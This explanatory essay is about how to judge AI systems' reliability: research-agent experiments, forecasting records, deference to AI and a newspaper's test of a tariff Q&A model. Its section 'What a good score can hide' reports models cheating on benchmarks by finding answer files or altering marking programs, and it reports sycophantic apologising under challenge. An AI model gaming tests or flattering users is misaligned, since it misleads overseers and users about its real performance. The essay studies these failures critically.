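The demand ratings work only where someone can mark the model's answers, because building the profile requires those marks. Many of the questions people most want advice on are difficult or impossible to mark. A scientist may need years to find out whether a line of research was worth pursuing. A government that adopts a long-range strategy never sees how the alternative would have turned out. Asking a model about past strategies is a poor test, because its training text describes their results. In ethics, no later event settles who was right, which is why Nguyen suspects that morality is a cognitive island.

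Research direction is the easiest of the three to test, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They asked the researchers behind two unpublished machine learning papers what question each paper was meant to answer. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ too much from what a model is used to. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to powerful processors. It could search the web, but the papers' findings weren't online. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper on their question as they would grade a conference submission.

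They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. People patched a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the research.

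The agents' first ideas were similar to the original authors', but they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both spent less than half of their $3,000.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own review tool rejected every draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The rejections don't show that the AI reviewers had good judgement, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers.

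An employer who had seen only the agents' engineering would have had good reason to trust them with the rest of the project. But on that same project, the agents were good at engineering and poor at judging what counts as a convincing result. A human researcher with the same technical skill would usually have learned some of that judgement too.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI system's work, and they had their own preferred way of answering the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared. They have not yet tested newer models this way. The method is also labour-intensive. The team spent over a hundred hours going through the agents' logs, according to their shorter account on the website AI as Normal Technology, and a novice could not do that work.

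Another way to test AI research is to submit papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Kirgis and colleagues explain that an acceptance means little, partly because reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results showed that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 is accepted is 88 per cent.

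Testing a model on questions that experts have already answered privately could work in other fields. A newspaper could ask economists for an unpublished assessment, give a model the same question and have the economists grade its answer. That would measure how close the model comes to good economists, although they might be wrong too. On an ethical question, people who disagree about the answer would also disagree about the grade. They could still check the model's factual claims and whether its verdict changes when an irrelevant detail is changed, but a model with bad values could pass both checks.

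### Proofs and forecasts

In mathematics, by contrast, checking can completely replace trust in the author's record. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language that a program such as Lean can read. The program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

Someone must still check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose a theorem concerns all numbers with two properties, but a mistake in one definition makes it impossible for any number to have both. The theorem is then true and easy to prove, but uninteresting. Checking a few definitions takes expertise, though much less than following a hundred pages of argument.

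Little of economics can be guaranteed in this way. A program can confirm that the calculations are correct and that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It can't confirm an assumption about how firms will respond to a tariff, which is what economists are most likely to disagree about.

Forecasts are harder to check than proofs but easier to check than policy advice, because events eventually show whether they were right. An AI system has won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament that people also enter. This is better evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, since a model can't have read the answers to questions about the future.

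A tournament win is better evidence of skill when the tournament has more questions. In the Good Judgment Project, the reliability of a single question was about 0.06. A tournament of 50 such questions would have a reliability of about 0.76, so skill would explain most of the differences between entrants, but the winner would probably also have been lucky. An AI system can forecast thousands of questions, so its developers could soon replace a single win with a much longer record. The system can also revise every forecast whenever there is news, which helps in a tournament but not when a journalist wants one answer today.

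A record from a seasonal forecasting tournament covers clearly worded questions about events that happen within a few months. It gives a journalist good reason to consult the system on whether a tariff will take effect by December. It is much weaker evidence that the system can judge whether the tariff is fair or will make the country richer over ten years. The tournament also tested the whole system, including any tools it used to search for news, so a chatbot built on the same model may not forecast as well.

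### What a good score can hide

A model may earn a high score by cheating, for example by finding a file that contains the answers or by altering the program that marks its work. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours of human work to over 270, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 20. Its score is 80 per cent if cheating counts as success and 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure. Excluding the 30 tasks gives 71 per cent, but this assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, and it may have cheated because they were too hard. A user whose own task offers no opportunity to cheat should start from 50 per cent.

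A score also doesn't show whether a system will report honestly on what it has done. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* calls for measuring what AI systems tend to do as well as what they are able to do. The two can separate in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol had a great deal of ability and sometimes cheated. The research agents fell short of what the task required, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. They dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them. (There was also no automatic marking program for them to deceive.)

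Users can test honesty separately by setting some tasks they know are impossible. For example, a user could ask for a summary of a report but leave out the last ten pages, which contain the conclusions. A model that describes the conclusions anyway is making them up, and its benchmark scores would not show that it does this.

Asking the model whether it is sure is less informative. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged the answers of 14 models with stock phrases such as "That's completely false", which gave no new evidence. In the 32,340 replies, the models usually sided with the user in tone, for example by praising or apologising, but kept their original claim 65 per cent of the time. A third of the replies contained an apology, and 59 per cent of those repeated the original claim, so an apology is a poor sign that the model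 has found a mistake.

A change of answer isn't a good sign either. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent, so whether an answer changes when challenged depends heavily on which model gave it. Alnasser and colleagues didn't record whether the original answers were right. Another language model did most of the labelling. Human labellers agreed on exactly what had happened to a claim only 69 per cent of the time, though they agreed more often on whether the model had kept it.

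The journalist might instead put the question to the same model five times. Five matching answers would be weaker evidence than agreement among five independent advisers, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If five independent advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and all say yes, the chance that they are right is about 99.9 per cent. Suppose five copies of a model are also each right 80 per cent of the time, but half the time all five give the same answer for the same reason, and otherwise they err independently. Their agreement then raises the chance of being right only from 80 to 85 per cent, and if they always share their errors, it stays at 80.

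Models from different companies are more independent, but they have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Disagreement between copies is more useful, because it shows that the answer depends on chance or on small differences in wording. A copy can also help if it has a different job. The review tool in the research experiment saw only the finished paper and found real faults that a second attempt at the same research might have repeated.

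### Replacing your own view or adding to it

Suppose a system has passed all these tests and is more reliable than its user in some field. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what the user should do with its answers. Philosophers call someone an epistemic authority for you if they are much better placed than you to find the truth about a subject and can help you find it. Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify, because authority depends on reliability and not on having beliefs.

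Preemptionism is the view that an authority's answer should replace your own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended it for human authorities. The main argument for it is that if a system has a better track record than you, you will do best by adopting its answers, and each time you let your own opinion interfere, you risk making a good answer worse.

Lange's first objection is that no authority knows everything. A patient may have a symptom that the doctor never heard about. He thinks the danger is greater with AI systems because their success encourages users to assume the systems have already considered everything. He also worries that people can become stuck with a bad authority. We notice hesitation or inconsistency in human experts, but an AI system may show few such signs while also influencing what else its users read. Finally, a user who discards their own reasons may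 get none in return, because many systems give an answer without an explanation. A doctor would then depend on a diagnosis without understanding it.

That last objection applies less to language models, which explain themselves at length, though the explanation may not reflect how they reached the answer.

Lange prefers the total evidence view, on which the system's answer is one strong reason among others. By default the user defers, but they should hold back or think again in any of four situations:

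1. The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A human expert or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system probably did not consider.

Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, you are right 70 per cent of the time, and your errors are unrelated to the system's. If you weigh both opinions, you should be 95 per cent sure of the system's answer when you agree with it and 79 per cent sure when you don't. You end up with the system's answer either way, so the track-record argument is correct about which answer to choose. But a preemptionist would be 90 per cent confident in both cases and would have no reason to check the disagreements more than the agreements.

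You should change a model's answer for your own reasons only when those reasons are unusually strong. A journalist who has seen an unpublished list of exemptions may know that a model's account of a tariff is out of date, even if the model is usually reliable. A vague feeling that the model is wrong would rarely justify changing its answer.

Lange adds that people who always defer may lose their skills. A radiologist who stops reading scans will eventually fail to notice when the program has gone wrong. This is a reason to keep forming your own view, although it takes time and may not improve today's decision.

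Lange's default is closer to preemptionism than his criticism of it suggests, since a user defers whenever none of the four situations applies. The list is also demanding enough that the default will seldom apply. Lange says that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, though some programs for reading medical scans and some specialised systems in finance and engineering come close. Under his first condition, a system's excellence at mathematics does not justify deferring to it on economics. On either view, a model with no tested record in economics is not yet an authority for the journalist, and its answer is one more piece of evidence to weigh according to whatever else is known about it.

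### Deciding about one unfamiliar task

Suppose a government publishes a long tariff order, and a newspaper wants a model to answer readers' questions about how much duty they will pay on particular goods. No one has tested any model on this order. The task requires reading legal text, finding the exemptions that apply, doing some arithmetic and recognising when the order doesn't settle the question.

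The newspaper can use existing records to choose which model to try first. Models that rank high in one subject tend to rank high in others, so one that leads in several is a reasonable candidate. A demand profile, if there is one, would also show which of these abilities is weakest and so where to look for mistakes. Neither the records nor the profile can show how often the model will be wrong about this order.

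To find out, the newspaper needs a customs specialist to answer real questions from readers. It should then put the same questions to the model, using the software that readers will use. It should include a few questions that the order doesn't answer, to check whether the model's replies acknowledge this.

The number of questions depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose each correct answer saves £10 of the specialist's time, and each wrong one costs £190 in complaints and corrections. The newspaper breaks even when the error rate *e* satisfies

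10 × (1 − *e*) = 190 × *e*,

which gives an *e* of 5 per cent. A model that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of answering 59 questions without a mistake. If the model gets all 59 right, the newspaper can be fairly confident that using it is worthwhile.

That test is short, but a model with an error rate of only 2 per cent, which would be well worth using, would pass just 30 per cent of the time. With 181 questions, the newspaper could allow up to four mistakes and still reject bad models just as reliably, while the model with the 2 per cent error rate would pass about 70 per cent of the time.

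At £10 a question, the longer test costs £1,810. A model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time saves an average of £6 a question after the cost of its mistakes, so the test pays for itself after about 300 questions. The test is a good investment if the newspaper expects thousands of questions, but if it expects 50, the specialist should answer them instead.

The average can also hide a weak spot. Suppose one question in 20 involves an exemption, or about nine of the 181. A model could get four of those nine wrong and still pass if it answered everything else correctly. It would then give the same wrong answer to every reader who asks about the same exempt product. The newspaper should therefore test exemptions separately, with enough questions to judge the model's answers on them, or send them all to the specialist. It should also repeat the test whenever the company updates the model.

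If importers use the answers to price their goods, a mistake might cost £9,990 instead of £190. The error rate would then have to be below 0.1 per cent, and the model would have to answer 2,995 test questions without a mistake for the newspaper to be as confident as before. Few newspapers could afford that test. It would be cheaper to have the model quote the clause behind each answer and have the specialist check it before anyone relies on the answer.
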